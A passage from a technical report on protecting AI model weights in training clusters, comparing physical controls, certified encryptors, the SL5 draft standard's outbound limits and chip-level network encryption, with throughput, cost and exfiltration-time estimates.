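If a hall is a controlled space, only the links that leave it need encryptors. A cable inside the hall is no easier to reach than the servers at its ends, whose memory holds the same data unencrypted. To keep the hall controlled, its owner must vet and supervise everyone who can touch a cable or a switch, including contractors and maintenance staff.

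Choosing links by the data they carry is much harder. In a ring all-reduce among *N* accelerators, the second half of the exchange passes the finished sums around the ring. A tap on one link therefore captures (*N* − 1)/*N* of the combined gradient for the part of the model that the ring handles, even though the ring may include thousands of accelerators. Some schemes also send the parameters themselves over the same network. An eavesdropper would still need taps in many rings to assemble a large model, but no link can safely be ignored on the grounds that its traffic is unimportant.

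Network links are at risk from forged packets as well as eavesdropping. *Designing Transport-Level Encryption for Datacenter Networks* (2024) cites an earlier project, ReDMArK, that demonstrated how an outsider could inject packets into an RDMA network. RDMA writes data directly into another machine's memory, so a forged packet could corrupt a training run without the operating system detecting it. An authentication tag on every packet would stop this, but only on links that have encryptors.

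Choosing which links to encrypt by location saves equipment and power only if little traffic crosses the boundary. Suppose the owner puts half the 100,000 accelerators in each of two halls and joins them with a non-blocking network. The links between the halls must carry 40 Pb/s in each direction, which requires 100,000 ASPs and 64 MW, as much as end-to-end encryption of the whole cluster. If the owner limits that connection to a tenth of the full rate, it needs 10,000 ASPs and 6.4 MW, or 80,000 KG-142s with a total list price of $13 billion. At a hundredth of the full rate, it needs 8,000 KG-142s, which would cost $1.3 billion and draw about 1.1 MW, but the developer would have to arrange training so that the two halls exchanged very little data.

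## Do classified supercomputers encrypt their internal networks?

Public documents from the US nuclear weapons laboratories indicate that classified supercomputers do not encrypt their internal networks. The laboratories encrypt the links between sites but appear to leave traffic inside the machine room unencrypted. Government policy allows this while the data stays in controlled space. An AI developer could set up a cluster the same way, but the security of its secrets would then depend on who can enter the machine room and whether the switches are trustworthy.

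### Where policy requires encryption

The Defense Department's security checklist, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Classified Transmission* (2026), allows classified information to be sent electronically over either a communications system that the NSA's director has authorised or a *protected distribution system* (PDS), which is cabling that carries unencrypted classified data and that its owner guards and inspects. An older version of the check, from STIG Viewer (2013), concerns SIPRNet, the department's network for Secret information. Inspectors using that version generally treat an area as unsafe for unencrypted traffic unless it is a SCIF or a space controlled at Secret or higher.

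A SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility) is a room or building that the government has accredited for the most closely held intelligence. Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705, issued in May 2010, governs these facilities. *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), from the US counterintelligence centre (NCSC), lists two standards under the directive, one for construction and one for accreditation. A SCIF must be accredited before it starts operating, according to NAVFAC Washington (2022), a Navy construction office. Agencies can keep other classified material outside a safe in an approved *open storage area* or secure room.

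CNSS's *Protected Distribution Systems (PDS)* (CNSSI 7003, 2015) sets the rules for the cabling between such rooms. It defines a *controlled access area* as a building or area under direct physical control, where unauthorised people are escorted or under continuous surveillance. A *limited access area* is the space around a cable where tampering is unlikely, or where somebody has legal authority to find and remove a tap. Any other area is uncontrolled. The table shows what a cable needs where the threat level is medium.

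| Area the cable crosses | Secret data | Top Secret data | SCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled for Top Secret | Nothing extra | Nothing extra | Category 1 |
| Controlled for Secret | Nothing extra | Category 1 | Category 1 |
| Controlled for Confidential | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 2 |
| Limited access | Category 2 | Category 2 | Category 2 |
| Uncontrolled | Encryption | Encryption | Encryption |

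Category 1 is a simple carrier, such as thick plastic pipe or armoured cable. Category 2 requires a sealed steel pipe, a buried or suspended pipe, an alarm, or guards who watch the cable continuously. Both ends of the cable must be in controlled areas suitable for the data or in a locked box.

A Top Secret supercomputer in a hall controlled for Top Secret needs no encryption between its racks. Once a cable enters an uncontrolled area, CNSS forbids guarded cabling and requires NSA-approved encryption. It also prefers approved encryption for links between sites. These rules apply to government agencies and their contractors when they handle classified information, and the official who authorises a system can accept deviations in writing. The rules do not apply to a company training its own model unless the work is classified.

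### Inside the laboratories' machine rooms

Three laboratories design US nuclear weapons: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. *An Architecture for Multi-Security Level Network Traffic* (Witzke, Gossage and Wiener, 2006) reported that such institutions traditionally put an entire classified network behind one large encryptor.

*Sandia HPC Network Infrastructure* (Naegle, 2008) describes the wiring of Red Storm, a Sandia supercomputer. Its processors used a dedicated network called SeaStar, and 50 Ethernet ports of 10 Gb/s connected it to the laboratory's switches, storage and visualisation machines. The diagrams label an encryptor beside the connection to the other laboratories and on outside access to storage. This placement suggests that the interior was unencrypted, though Naegle does not say so.

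The difference in speed supports the inference. In a demonstration, Red Storm moved 30 gigabytes per second (240 Gb/s) through its Ethernet ports, while the encrypted connection to the other laboratories had a capacity of 4 Gb/s. The encryptors then in use ran at 1 Gb/s, so Sandia would have needed 500 at the machine's end of those ports alone, and SeaStar would still have been unencrypted.

Sandia also had to keep users of the same machine apart. It built Red Storm to work in two separate security environments. Naegle proposed adding more, including one for SCI, by giving each isolated programme its own storage and dedicated time slots on the processors. Because programmes would never have used the processors at the same time, the separation would not have relied on encrypting traffic between racks.

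Livermore's Sequoia supercomputer completed its move to classified computing in April 2013, according to R&D World's *NNSA Sequoia Supercomputer Transitions to Classified Work* (2013). IBM had built the network controllers into Sequoia's processor chips and used its own link format, so Livermore could hardly have inserted encryptors between the processors.

Newer networks are no easier to encrypt. MeriTalk reported in June 2026 that Livermore had deployed Lynx, a cluster of 952 servers for nuclear weapons simulation and other national security work. Its 400 Gb/s network uses Omni-Path, a rival to InfiniBand. Whether or not Lynx handles classified data, no maker appears to sell a Type 1 encryptor for Omni-Path, and the KG-142 runs at a quarter of the network's speed.

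The Defense Department also uses a building to protect its shared classified computers. Route Fifty's *AF Research Lab launches shared classified supercomputing* (2019) reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory broke ground on a facility in Ohio for four supercomputers that work above the Secret level. Less is public about classified clouds. Sandia National Laboratories' *Information & Security Engineering* describes a Secret cloud for email and collaboration across the nuclear weapons sites, but neither Sandia nor the commercial cloud companies seem to have published how their classified data centres are wired internally.

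### Encryptors between the laboratories

Classified supercomputers needed encryptors on the links between machine rooms but not within the rooms. Daukantas (2000), in *Energy works on high-end supercomputer WANs*, reported that most nuclear weapons data required Type 1 encryption and that the laboratories wanted 100 Gb/s between their supercomputers by 2004. No encryptor on the market came close to that speed, and Sandia had been designing its own for several years.

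| Date | Equipment | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Sandia prototype encryptor | 155 Mb/s |
| 1998 | Sandia prototype circuit board | 2.5 Gb/s; method also viable at 10 Gb/s |
| 1999 | Sandia encryption chip | 6.7 Gb/s in tests; 9.3 Gb/s in simulation |
| 2001–2005 | Encrypted link between laboratories | 2.5 Gb/s |
| 2007 | Four encryptors at each site | 4 Gb/s |
| 2008 | 10 Gb/s encryptor, on test | 9.3 Gb/s each way |
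| 2019 or later | Classified link between laboratories | 100 Gb/s |

The early devices were for ATM, which telephone companies used to send data in small, fixed-size cells. Pierson's *Scalable end-to-end ATM encryption test results* described a prototype for a 155 Mb/s line. Pierson and Witzke's *Final Report for the Scaled Asynchronous Transfer Mode (ATM) Encryption* (1998) then showed that their methods could work at 10 Gb/s, using a board with eleven programmable chips.

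Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia researchers develop world's fastest encryptor* explains how the team went on to make a single fast chip. It ran DES, the US encryption standard before AES, which scrambles each 64-bit block in 16 rounds. Earlier chips sent a block through one circuit 16 times, while Sandia's was a pipeline with a separate circuit for each round. At one block per clock cycle and 105 MHz, its rate was

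105 × 10⁶ × 64 = 6.7 Gb/s,

which was as fast as the test equipment could go. The chip could also change keys on every clock cycle, so one device could serve many connections without pausing. That makes it less likely that the 32-association limit on today's Ethernet encryptors comes from switching keys in the cipher.

The NSA commissioned GTE to build a classified version. Route Fifty's *High-speed ATM encryptor, certified by NSA* (2000) reported that the Energy Department, which owns the laboratories, had commissioned a 2.4 Gb/s encryptor called UltraFastlane from General Dynamics. These were probably the same project, since General Dynamics had bought GTE's government systems business in 1999. UltraFastlane's predecessor, Fastlane, was the first Type 1 encryptor for ATM and ran at 622 Mb/s.

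By 2005, each of the four sites had an UltraFastlane, and the network ran at 2.5 Gb/s, a fortieth of the speed planned for 2004. The laboratories then switched to IP over Ethernet lines and put four 1 Gb/s TACLANEs at each site. Their software split each transfer into four streams. Naegle reported typical speeds of 1.6 Gb/s and up to 3.2 Gb/s with careful tuning. *Network Operations at Sandia National Laboratories* (Rarick, 2007) shows encryptors on the connections from each site's supercomputing router to the long-distance network.

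Naegle's team next tested a 10 Gb/s IP encryptor, whose throughput depended heavily on packet size. It carried 9.48 Gb/s with 1,440-byte packets, which were still small enough to send whole after encryption. With 1,500-byte packets, which it had to split into fragments, throughput fell to 680 kilobits per second, about 14,000 times slower. With 9,000-byte packets, it reached 9.91 Gb/s when the network accepted them whole. On the link to California, which had a 30-millisecond delay, it carried 9.3 Gb/s in each direction at once. This is better evidence than a datasheet that high-assurance encryptors can run near their rated speed over long distances, but the test used a traffic generator and covered only one pair of sites.

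The device was probably the KG-245X from the US defence contractor L-3, which Witzke and colleagues listed as a 10 Gb/s Type 1 product in 2006. If the NSA had certified it at that speed, IP encryptors have been limited to 10 Gb/s for about twenty years, rather than the eleven since the TACLANE-10G was certified.

Prices have also stopped falling quickly. Witzke and colleagues calculated that Type 1 encryption cost about $133,000 per megabit per second with a 1984 device and $4.50 with the KG-245X 22 years later, a nearly 30,000-fold drop. At its 2025 list price, the KG-142 costs $1.67 per megabit per second, only a 2.7-fold drop over the following two decades, before adjusting for inflation.

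*Remote Computing Enablement*, an undated poster by Heer, Santos and colleagues about work since 2019, lists the speed of the classified network between the laboratories as 100 Gb/s. It does not name the encryptor, but the KG-142 runs at that rate. The laboratories therefore reached their 2004 target at least fifteen years late. Witzke and colleagues had warned that encryptors typically lag a generation behind network equipment in throughput.

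### Encryption at the storage system

Inline encryption has entered supercomputing centres through their storage systems. General Dynamics markets the KG-540B to these centres to encrypt files on an InfiniBand storage network. Encryption matters more for storage than for the links between processors because disks keep their data after they leave the room.

Encrypting checkpoints, the saved copies of a model from which training can resume after a failure, is much easier than encrypting the traffic between accelerators. At the 32 Gb/s that General Dynamics lists, one KG-540B would take about 42 minutes to encrypt a 10-terabyte checkpoint, or 83 minutes if that rate is the sum of both directions. Fifty of them in parallel would take less than two minutes either way. A developer can save checkpoints in the background, so a delay of a few minutes is acceptable. An all-reduce between accelerators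 happens at every training step, and the accelerators may have to wait for it.

Witzke and colleagues proposed taking encryption further into classified networks by putting small encryptors in front of individual servers and workstations, so that classified and open traffic could share the same switches. This is close to the end-to-end design for an AI cluster, but they had office networks in mind. They expected it to save money by removing duplicate equipment, but warned that key management would grow at least as fast as the number of encryptors, that faults would be harder to trace, and that many scattered devices would be harder to guard than one.

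### Would an unencrypted interior protect a frontier cluster?

There is a good argument for copying the laboratories' approach. They use it to protect nuclear weapons data, and encrypting the cables would do little against a technician with unrestricted access to the servers.

The argument holds only if no such technician gets in. CNSS allows uncleared people into a controlled area only with an escort or under continuous surveillance. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs constant maintenance, and the owner may rely on outside staff to repair servers, cooling and power equipment. Escorting them all would be expensive, but a hall where they work without an escort or continuous surveillance doesn't meet the standard that justified leaving the network unencrypted. Witzke and colleagues point out that even cleared people may see only the data their jobs require. Most AI developers would have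 to create an equivalent rule for model parameters.

The laboratories also isolate their classified networks. In 2007, Sandia had more than 3,800 machines on a classified network separate from its open and restricted networks, and another 1,100 standalone classified machines. Isolation limits the damage a compromised switch can do. Malicious software on a switch can copy all the traffic that passes through it, but the attacker still has to get the copy out of the building. If the only outside connection is through an encryptor that communicates solely with other classified sites, the attacker receives nothing useful.

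A commercial cluster may have many more outside connections than a classified one. Staff log in from offices, software arrives from the internet, and finished models go to data centres that serve customers. An attacker could try to take over a switch remotely through its management connection and send copied data out the same way. Locked doors, sealed pipes and hop-by-hop encryption don't stop this. End-to-end encryption would protect against a compromised switch but not a compromised server.

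The laboratories' practice is therefore good evidence about isolated halls with vetted staff and trusted switches, but weak evidence about halls protected only by fences, badges and cameras.

### A campus with several buildings

An owner who extends the same approach to several buildings has to guard the cables between them. CNSS allows these cables to carry even Top Secret data unencrypted if they run in a pipe at least a metre underground on land the owner controls. In a medium-threat location, 20 centimetres of concrete must surround the pipe, and the owner must lock or alarm every manhole. For Top Secret data, a trained person must check the route at four random times a day, looking for disturbance up to five metres on either side.

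The cost of guarding a conduit hardly depends on how much data it carries. A full-speed connection between two halls of 50,000 accelerators each needs 50,000 links of 800 Gb/s, or 100,000 fibres if each link uses one fibre each way. Those fibres would fit into 29 cables of 3,456 fibres, but encrypting the links would take 100,000 TACLANE-ASPs. At this scale, protecting the cables with concrete and patrols is far cheaper than encrypting the traffic.

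CNSS describes the purpose of guarded cabling as detecting intruders rather than keeping them out, so a thief could copy an AI model's parameters before an inspection finds the tap. Four inspections a day leave an average gap of six hours, during which a tap on one busy 800 Gb/s link could copy about 2 petabytes. The parameters of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes at two bytes each. One link normally carries only part of them, but a thief needs to copy them only once.

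An alarm on the pipe shortens the gap. CNSS requires security staff to respond within 15 minutes, but a link can carry 90 terabytes in that time. The owner also has to decide in advance when an alarm should stop transmission. For a training cluster, the safest rule would be to cut the link automatically, even though each false alarm would interrupt the run.

A commercial campus would also do poorly on several risk factors that CNSS tells agencies to assess, including uncleared people or foreign nationals nearby, unrelated tenants in the same building, other infrastructure close to the cable that needs maintenance, and dependence on contract guards. A developer could reduce some of these risks by buying the whole site and hiring its own guards, but construction crews would remain a problem on a campus that opens one hall while building the next.

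Some layouts rule out guarded cabling. If a developer rents the first and fourth floors of a building but does not control the two floors between them, CNSS requires encryption for classified data on cables that pass through those two floors, even inside steel pipe. The operator must also own or lease the ground above a buried cable, so a campus split by a public road may need encryptors at the crossing.

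## What can certified encryptors carry between sites?

With one KG-142 at each end of a link, a developer can send the parameters of a trillion-parameter model to another city in under three minutes. Training a model across several sites takes from one to about a hundred devices per site, depending on the method. Certified encryptors are therefore fast enough for links across ground the developer does not control. It is less clear whether a model's parameters should cross those links. A draft security standard for AI developers would confine them to a single building and limit how fast any data can leave it.

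### Moving a model

To run a trillion-parameter model, a site needs only the model's 2 TB of parameters. To resume training, it also needs the optimizer state, usually two running averages per parameter that the software uses to set the size of each update. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues at Google, 2026) puts the total at three times the size of the parameters.

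The table applies that factor to a trillion-parameter model and to DeepSeek-R1, a published model with 671 billion parameters. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) gives the size of one set of DeepSeek-R1's gradients as 1.34 TB, and the model's parameters take up the same space at the same precision. The last row assumes four bytes per value instead of two. All times exclude overhead.

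| Data | Size | 1 Gb/s | 10 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s | 800 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, trillion-parameter model | 2 TB | 4.4 h | 27 min | 160 s | 20 s |
| Full checkpoint, DeepSeek-R1 | 4 TB | 8.9 h | 54 min | 5.4 min | 40 s |
| Full checkpoint, trillion-parameter model | 6 TB | 13 h | 80 min | 8 min | 60 s |
| Same checkpoint at four bytes per value | 12 TB | 27 h | 2.7 h | 16 min | 2 min |

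Encryption adds a percent or two to these times if the frames are large, but other parts of the system can add much more. On a link with a 30-millisecond round trip, the sender has to keep 375 megabytes in transit to fill 100 Gb/s, and 3 gigabytes to fill 800 Gb/s. Storage at both ends must also keep up, which at 800 Gb/s means 100 gigabytes per second. The nuclear laboratories typically got 1.6 Gb/s out of four 1 Gb/s encryptors, so a careless setup could easily double the times in the table.

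Even so, a developer who copies a 6 TB checkpoint to a second site every hour needs an average of 13 Gb/s. One pair of KG-142s, at a list price of $333,500, could send each checkpoint in eight minutes. A pair of TACLANE-ES10s could send one every hour and a half.

### Networks that join training sites

Some developers want to do more than send copies between sites. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated long-distance optical network that links its Fairwater data centres in Atlanta and Wisconsin and also connects to its older AI supercomputers. Microsoft added more than 120,000 miles of fibre across the United States in a year. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, general manager Alistair Speirs describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". The trade publication Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*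 explains that the design separates traffic within a rack, within a site and between sites.

Microsoft's announcement gives 800 Gb/s for each GPU's connection inside a site but no capacity for the network between sites. Suppose, for illustration, that a trunk between two sites carries 1 Pb/s in each direction. General Dynamics advertises 800 Gb/s and 640 W per TACLANE-ASP chassis, so each end would need 1,250 of them. They would fill 30 racks and draw 800 kW, or 0.4% of the power of a 200 MW cluster. With certified KG-142s, each end would need 10,000 devices, which together would draw 1.4 MW and have a list price of $1.7 billion.

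A training run may need far less than this. If each site holds complete copies of the model, its accelerators can add up their gradients locally and send the other site a single combined set. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest 10 seconds as a reasonable order of magnitude for one training step. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, each of two sites would then send 1.34 TB every 10 seconds, which is 1.1 Tb/s. Eleven KG-142s at each site could carry that if the exchange overlapped completely with the computation.

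If the accelerators had to wait for the exchange and the developer wanted it done in one second, each site would need 108 KG-142s, with a combined list price of $18 million, or 14 TACLANE-ASPs. The 1 Pb/s trunk would complete the exchange in 11 milliseconds. A developer would need that much capacity only to run many jobs at once or to split a single copy of the model between sites. Splitting a copy over hundreds of miles is a bad idea anyway, because the accelerators would have to wait for signals to travel between sites many times in each step.

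### Training methods that communicate less

Researchers have cut the traffic much further by letting sites train independently for longer. The best-known method is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Every site starts from the same parameters, trains on its own data for *H* steps, and subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The sites average these differences, and a second optimizer uses the average to update the old parameters. Every site then starts the next round from the updated parameters. Because the sites communicate only once every *H* steps, total traffic falls by a factor of *H*.

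The original method sends everything in one burst, so it needs a fast link that is idle most of the time. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, cuts the model into fragments and sends one at a time while training continues. Decoupled DiLoCo, by Douillard and colleagues, then removed the need for sites to wait for each other. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, merges them and sends back the result. The main experiments used 24 fragments and exchanged each one every 24 steps.

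They also simulated the bandwidth eight data centres would need to keep their accelerators computing 95% of the time, using a 5-billion-parameter model. The table starts with their figures for five-second steps. The third column multiplies them by 200 to estimate the needs of a trillion-parameter model with steps of the same length.

| Method | 5 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters | KG-142s per site |
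|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, gradients exchanged every step | 40 Gb/s | 8,000 Gb/s | 80 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 bits per value | 0.68 Gb/s | 136 Gb/s | 2 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits per value | 0.17 Gb/s | 34 Gb/s | 1 |

The announcement accompanying *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) compares 198 Gb/s for conventional training with 0.84 Gb/s for Decoupled DiLoCo, a 236-fold reduction. Both figures are for one-second training steps, and the lower one includes compression to 4 bits. At 16 bits the requirement is 3.3 Gb/s, a 60-fold reduction. Compression to 4 bits raised a 2-billion-parameter model's prediction error by only 0.09%, but compression to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

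Google has also tried the method over real distances. Douillard reports that his team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. The paper calls this comparison somewhat contrived, because the team had not reserved extra bandwidth for the conventional run as a developer would. A TACLANE-10G could have encrypted each of these links.

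Others have measured similar savings on small systems. Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained an 8-billion-parameter model on two servers that exchanged updates every 500 steps, which cut the traffic between them from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports a drop from 200,000 GB to 94 GB for a small language model on two machines that exchanged updates every 128 steps, and to 6.7 GB with the paper's own method. Exchanging updates every 128 steps should by itself cut traffic only 128-fold, so something else about the baseline must account for the rest of the 2,100-fold drop to 94 GB. The further 14-fold saving, from 94 GB to 6.7 GB, is a fairer measure of the new method, and it came with almost no loss in quality.

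The main doubt is whether this works for frontier models. Douillard and colleagues matched conventional training only on models of up to 9 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the size in the table above. Quality held steady up to eight sites but dropped slightly at sixteen, though they expect the drop to go away with larger models. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) points out that earlier work mostly compared how well models predict text, and rarely how well they perform tasks after further training. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) notes that DiLoCo depends on successful synchronisation to stop the copies from drifting apart, so the sites cannot ignore a failed exchange.

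Decoupled DiLoCo copes better with interruptions, including encryptor failures. If one fails, the affected site can keep training on slightly old parameters while staff replace the encryptor, and the other sites carry on. A site that has been disconnected for longer needs a complete copy of the parameters and optimizer state, and it has 24 steps to get one before the system has to wait. With a trillion parameters and 10-second steps, the copy needs 200 Gb/s, which requires two more KG-142s.

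However, low-communication training makes the remaining traffic more sensitive. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the sites send fragments of the model's parameters. With 10-second steps and an exchange every 24 steps, the entire model crosses the link every four minutes. An eavesdropper who broke the encryption could copy the parameters directly instead of reconstructing them from gradients collected in many places.

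### Keeping the parameters in one building

The Security Level 5 (SL5) Task Force is working on a standard for protecting AI systems from the most capable governments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes it as a nonprofit project that brings together people from AI laboratories, data centre companies and national security. The name comes from the highest security level in a 2024 report by RAND, a US research institute. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 highly skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion.

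The draft puts all the sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. This network can span several cities, with encryptors at the edge of each facility. It contains *weight enclaves*, isolated areas for every system that reads a protected model's parameters (its *weights*), including the accelerators that train or run it. Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and no network link may join two enclaves directly. Hardware at the boundary limits how fast data can leave. Data too large to send at that rate has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as disks.

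Encryptors and outbound limits protect against different attackers. An encryptor stops someone who taps the line, but it will faithfully encrypt stolen parameters if a compromised server sends them. A rate limit works even if the attacker controls the servers and nobody notices. In the simplest case,

time to steal the model = size of the parameters ÷ outbound limit.

Thiergart and colleagues don't set a specific limit, and leave each developer to choose one based on its model and the threats it faces. The table gives the time needed to transfer a trillion-parameter model. The last column assumes that the thief first compresses each parameter to 4 bits, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate but still useful.

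| Outbound limit | 2 TB (16 bits per parameter) | 0.5 TB (4 bits per parameter) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kb/s | 5.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 1 Mb/s | 185 days | 46 days |
| 10 Mb/s | 19 days | 4.6 days |
| 100 Mb/s | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 Gb/s | 4.4 hours | 67 minutes |
| 100 Gb/s | 160 seconds | 40 seconds |

These are the shortest possible times, because they assume the thief uses the entire limit, which would block all legitimate traffic and give him away. Using only a tenth of it to avoid notice would take ten times as long, and the draft also requires monitoring for unusual traffic. A slow encryptor cannot serve as the limit, because even the slowest certified ones run at 100 Mb/s, so the full model could leave in under two days.

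Outbound limits also appear outside the SL5 draft. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic includes them among its ASL-3 safeguards, the security measures it adopted in 2025 for its more dangerous models.

A limit is practical only if the enclave's legitimate output is much smaller than the model, and Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a model like DeepSeek-R1 outputs at most 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second per GPU, and allow two bytes per token. At that rate, a rack of 72 GPUs would produce at most 1.4 megabytes a second and take 16 days to send out 2 TB of answers. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would produce 2 gigabytes a second and take 17 minutes. Any limit low enough to prevent a quick theft from that cluster would also cut off most of its customers.

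Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a developer that uses its best model for its own research, where most of the output can stay inside the enclave. They suggest removing the model's reasoning text before answers leave, sending out summaries instead of raw results, or having the protected model write experiment plans for weaker models outside to carry out. At a limit of about half a megabit per second, stealing 2 TB would take a year, but the enclave could still send out some 32,000 tokens a second, which is a lot of text for a research staff to read.

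### The cost to multi-site training

The same limit rules out training across sites over a network. With an exchange every 24 steps and 10-second steps, each Decoupled DiLoCo site sends 360 copies of the model a day. A limit that makes stealing the model take a year allows only one copy a year, about 1/130,000 of that traffic. Exchanging updates every 500 steps at 4 bits per value cuts the traffic to the equivalent of about four copies a day, still about 1,600 times the limit. Better compression is unlikely to close that gap, because the updates that keep two copies of a model in sync are a large part of what a thief would want.

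A courier who delivers a petabyte on disks once a day moves an average of 93 Gb/s, nearly as much as a KG-142, but the delay is a problem for training. At 10 seconds a step, each site would train alone for 8,640 steps between deliveries, 17 times the longest interval in the 2025 momentum experiments. In those experiments, lengthening the interval from 128 to 512 steps worsened DiLoCo's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 35.35 to 36.37 on two machines. Thiergart and colleagues offer daily exchange by disk only as a speculative option for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts. They acknowledge that multi-site training may prove infeasible under their rules.

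This is a serious objection for a developer with several large sites. Microsoft argues that the largest training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any single facility. If that is right, a developer that adopts the rule would have to train smaller models than its competitors, or train them more slowly. But Microsoft says that one Fairwater site can join hundreds of thousands of GPUs in a single network. A developer with a site of that size could probably follow the rule for now, though it would have to plan the building years ahead.

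A compromise would let two sites act as one enclave, joined only by encryptors that communicate with each other. The draft already accepts encrypted links between facilities for less sensitive traffic. It requires two encryptors in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. Both need validation at Level 3 or above under FIPS 140-3, the current version of the government's commercial standard. The draft describes Type 1 devices as a higher standard that "may be preferable" if the government cooperates.

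Using Type 1 devices for both halves of the pair would be awkward. The two obvious suppliers are General Dynamics and Viasat, but General Dynamics' fastest certified Ethernet encryptor, the TACLANE-ES10, runs at 10 Gb/s, so each Viasat KG-142 would need ten of them in series with it. If the NSA certified the 400 Gb/s modules, each end of a 1 Pb/s trunk could combine 1,250 TACLANE-ASPs with 10,000 KG-142s, for a total of 2.2 MW. For the 34 Gb/s that low-communication training might need, one KG-142 and four TACLANE-ES10s at each site would be enough.

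Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether even several encryptors in series can protect a long-distance link from a hostile state. The US government is more confident in approved equipment, which already protects the nuclear laboratories' classified traffic between sites. A developer with access to Type 1 devices would therefore have a good case for relaxing the rule if the concern is wiretaps. The case is weaker for insiders and compromised servers, because every site that holds the model adds more staff to vet and more machines from which someone could steal it.

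## Can encryption built into chips reach the same assurance?

Commercial chips already encrypt much faster than any certified device. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs can encrypt several terabits per second of traffic to neighbouring GPUs, and network cards can encrypt RDMA at close to the speed of their ports. In tests on an eight-GPU server, encryption made training steps 11% to 24% longer. But NSA certification also covers how a device keeps plain and encrypted data apart, who controls the keys and what happens when a part fails. No AI accelerator or data centre switch appears to have a Type 1 certification.

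### Switches and network cards

Many Ethernet switches have MACsec circuits at their ports, which encrypt each frame as it leaves the switch. According to *Network Security For AI/HPC*, an article in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, MACsec and IPsec can both reach terabits per second because they use AES-GCM. Makers of long-distance optical equipment sell a similar function that encrypts everything on one wavelength of light, including the frame addresses. MACsec and optical encryption both work hop by hop, so the equipment at each end of a link still handles the data unencrypted.

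IPsec in a network card avoids this, because only the cards hold keys. Dedicated circuits are essential for speed. *A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (2024) reports that Nvidia's BlueField card ran IPsec about 10 times faster in hardware than in software. On a card with a programmable chip, the gain was 19-fold for 64-byte packets and 483-fold for 1,500-byte packets.

*Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) argues that IPsec is still too slow for RDMA and moves the encryption into a programmable switch. The Air Force thesis measured nearly 86 Gb/s on a 100 Gb/s card, which suggests that IPsec is fast enough, at least at that speed. The switch design leaves traffic unencrypted on the cable from the server to the switch. It also uses 128-bit AES keys, while the NSA's rules for classified systems call for 256-bit keys.

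IPsec's main weakness in a large cluster is that each network card needs a separate security association for every partner. Google designed an alternative, PSP, for its own data centres and published it in 2022. The receiving card computes each connection's key from a master key it holds and a number in the packet, so it does not need a table of keys. *Designing Transport-Level Encryption for Datacenter Networks* calls PSP more scalable than IPsec but notes that it works only with particular cards.

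The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, a group of chip and network companies, has written a new transport protocol for AI clusters to replace today's RDMA over Ethernet. It released version 1.0 in June 2025 and had reached 1.0.3 by July 2026 (Ultra Ethernet Consortium, *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes*, 2026). *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Opsasnick, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a transport that network cards could run entirely in hardware. Its security layer is the Transport Security Sublayer (TSS).

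TSS solves several of the problems that an external encryptor causes. According to Rambus, which sells circuit designs for it, TSS encrypts the payload and can authenticate the network headers while leaving the routing and load-balancing information readable. Switches can therefore spread traffic and mark congestion as usual without holding any keys. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* adds that IPsec does not identify which job a packet belongs to, which matters when several customers share a cluster.

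An eavesdropper can read the headers and learn which accelerators communicate, when and how much, and possibly how the developer has divided the model. TSS also relies on keys that a whole group shares, as heise online's *The new standard for Ethernet in AI clusters* explains. This keeps the number of keys manageable, but one stolen key exposes the whole group's traffic.

| Method | Where the keys are | Speed | What stays readable |
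|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | Each switch port | Terabits per second | Ethernet addresses on the cable; everything inside the switches |
| IPsec | Network card | 86 Gb/s measured on a 100 Gb/s card | Outer IP header |
| PSP | Network card | No measurement found | Outer headers |
| Ultra Ethernet TSS | Network card | No measurement found | Routing and load-balancing headers |
| NVLink encryption (Blackwell) | GPU | 82–89% of the unencrypted rate | Timing and volume of traffic |

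### Encrypted NVLink

The most detailed measurements are in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). *Confidential computing* keeps a customer's data encrypted wherever the operator of the machine could otherwise read it, including in the processor's memory and on the links between GPUs. The hardware also signs a record of the software it has loaded, a step called *attestation*, so that the customer can check the machine before sending it any secrets. Asad and Grunseid ran the same work with and without this protection on one server with Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs, using four of the GPUs for the bandwidth and latency tests and all eight for the training runs.

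| Test | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads between GPUs, total | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12% |
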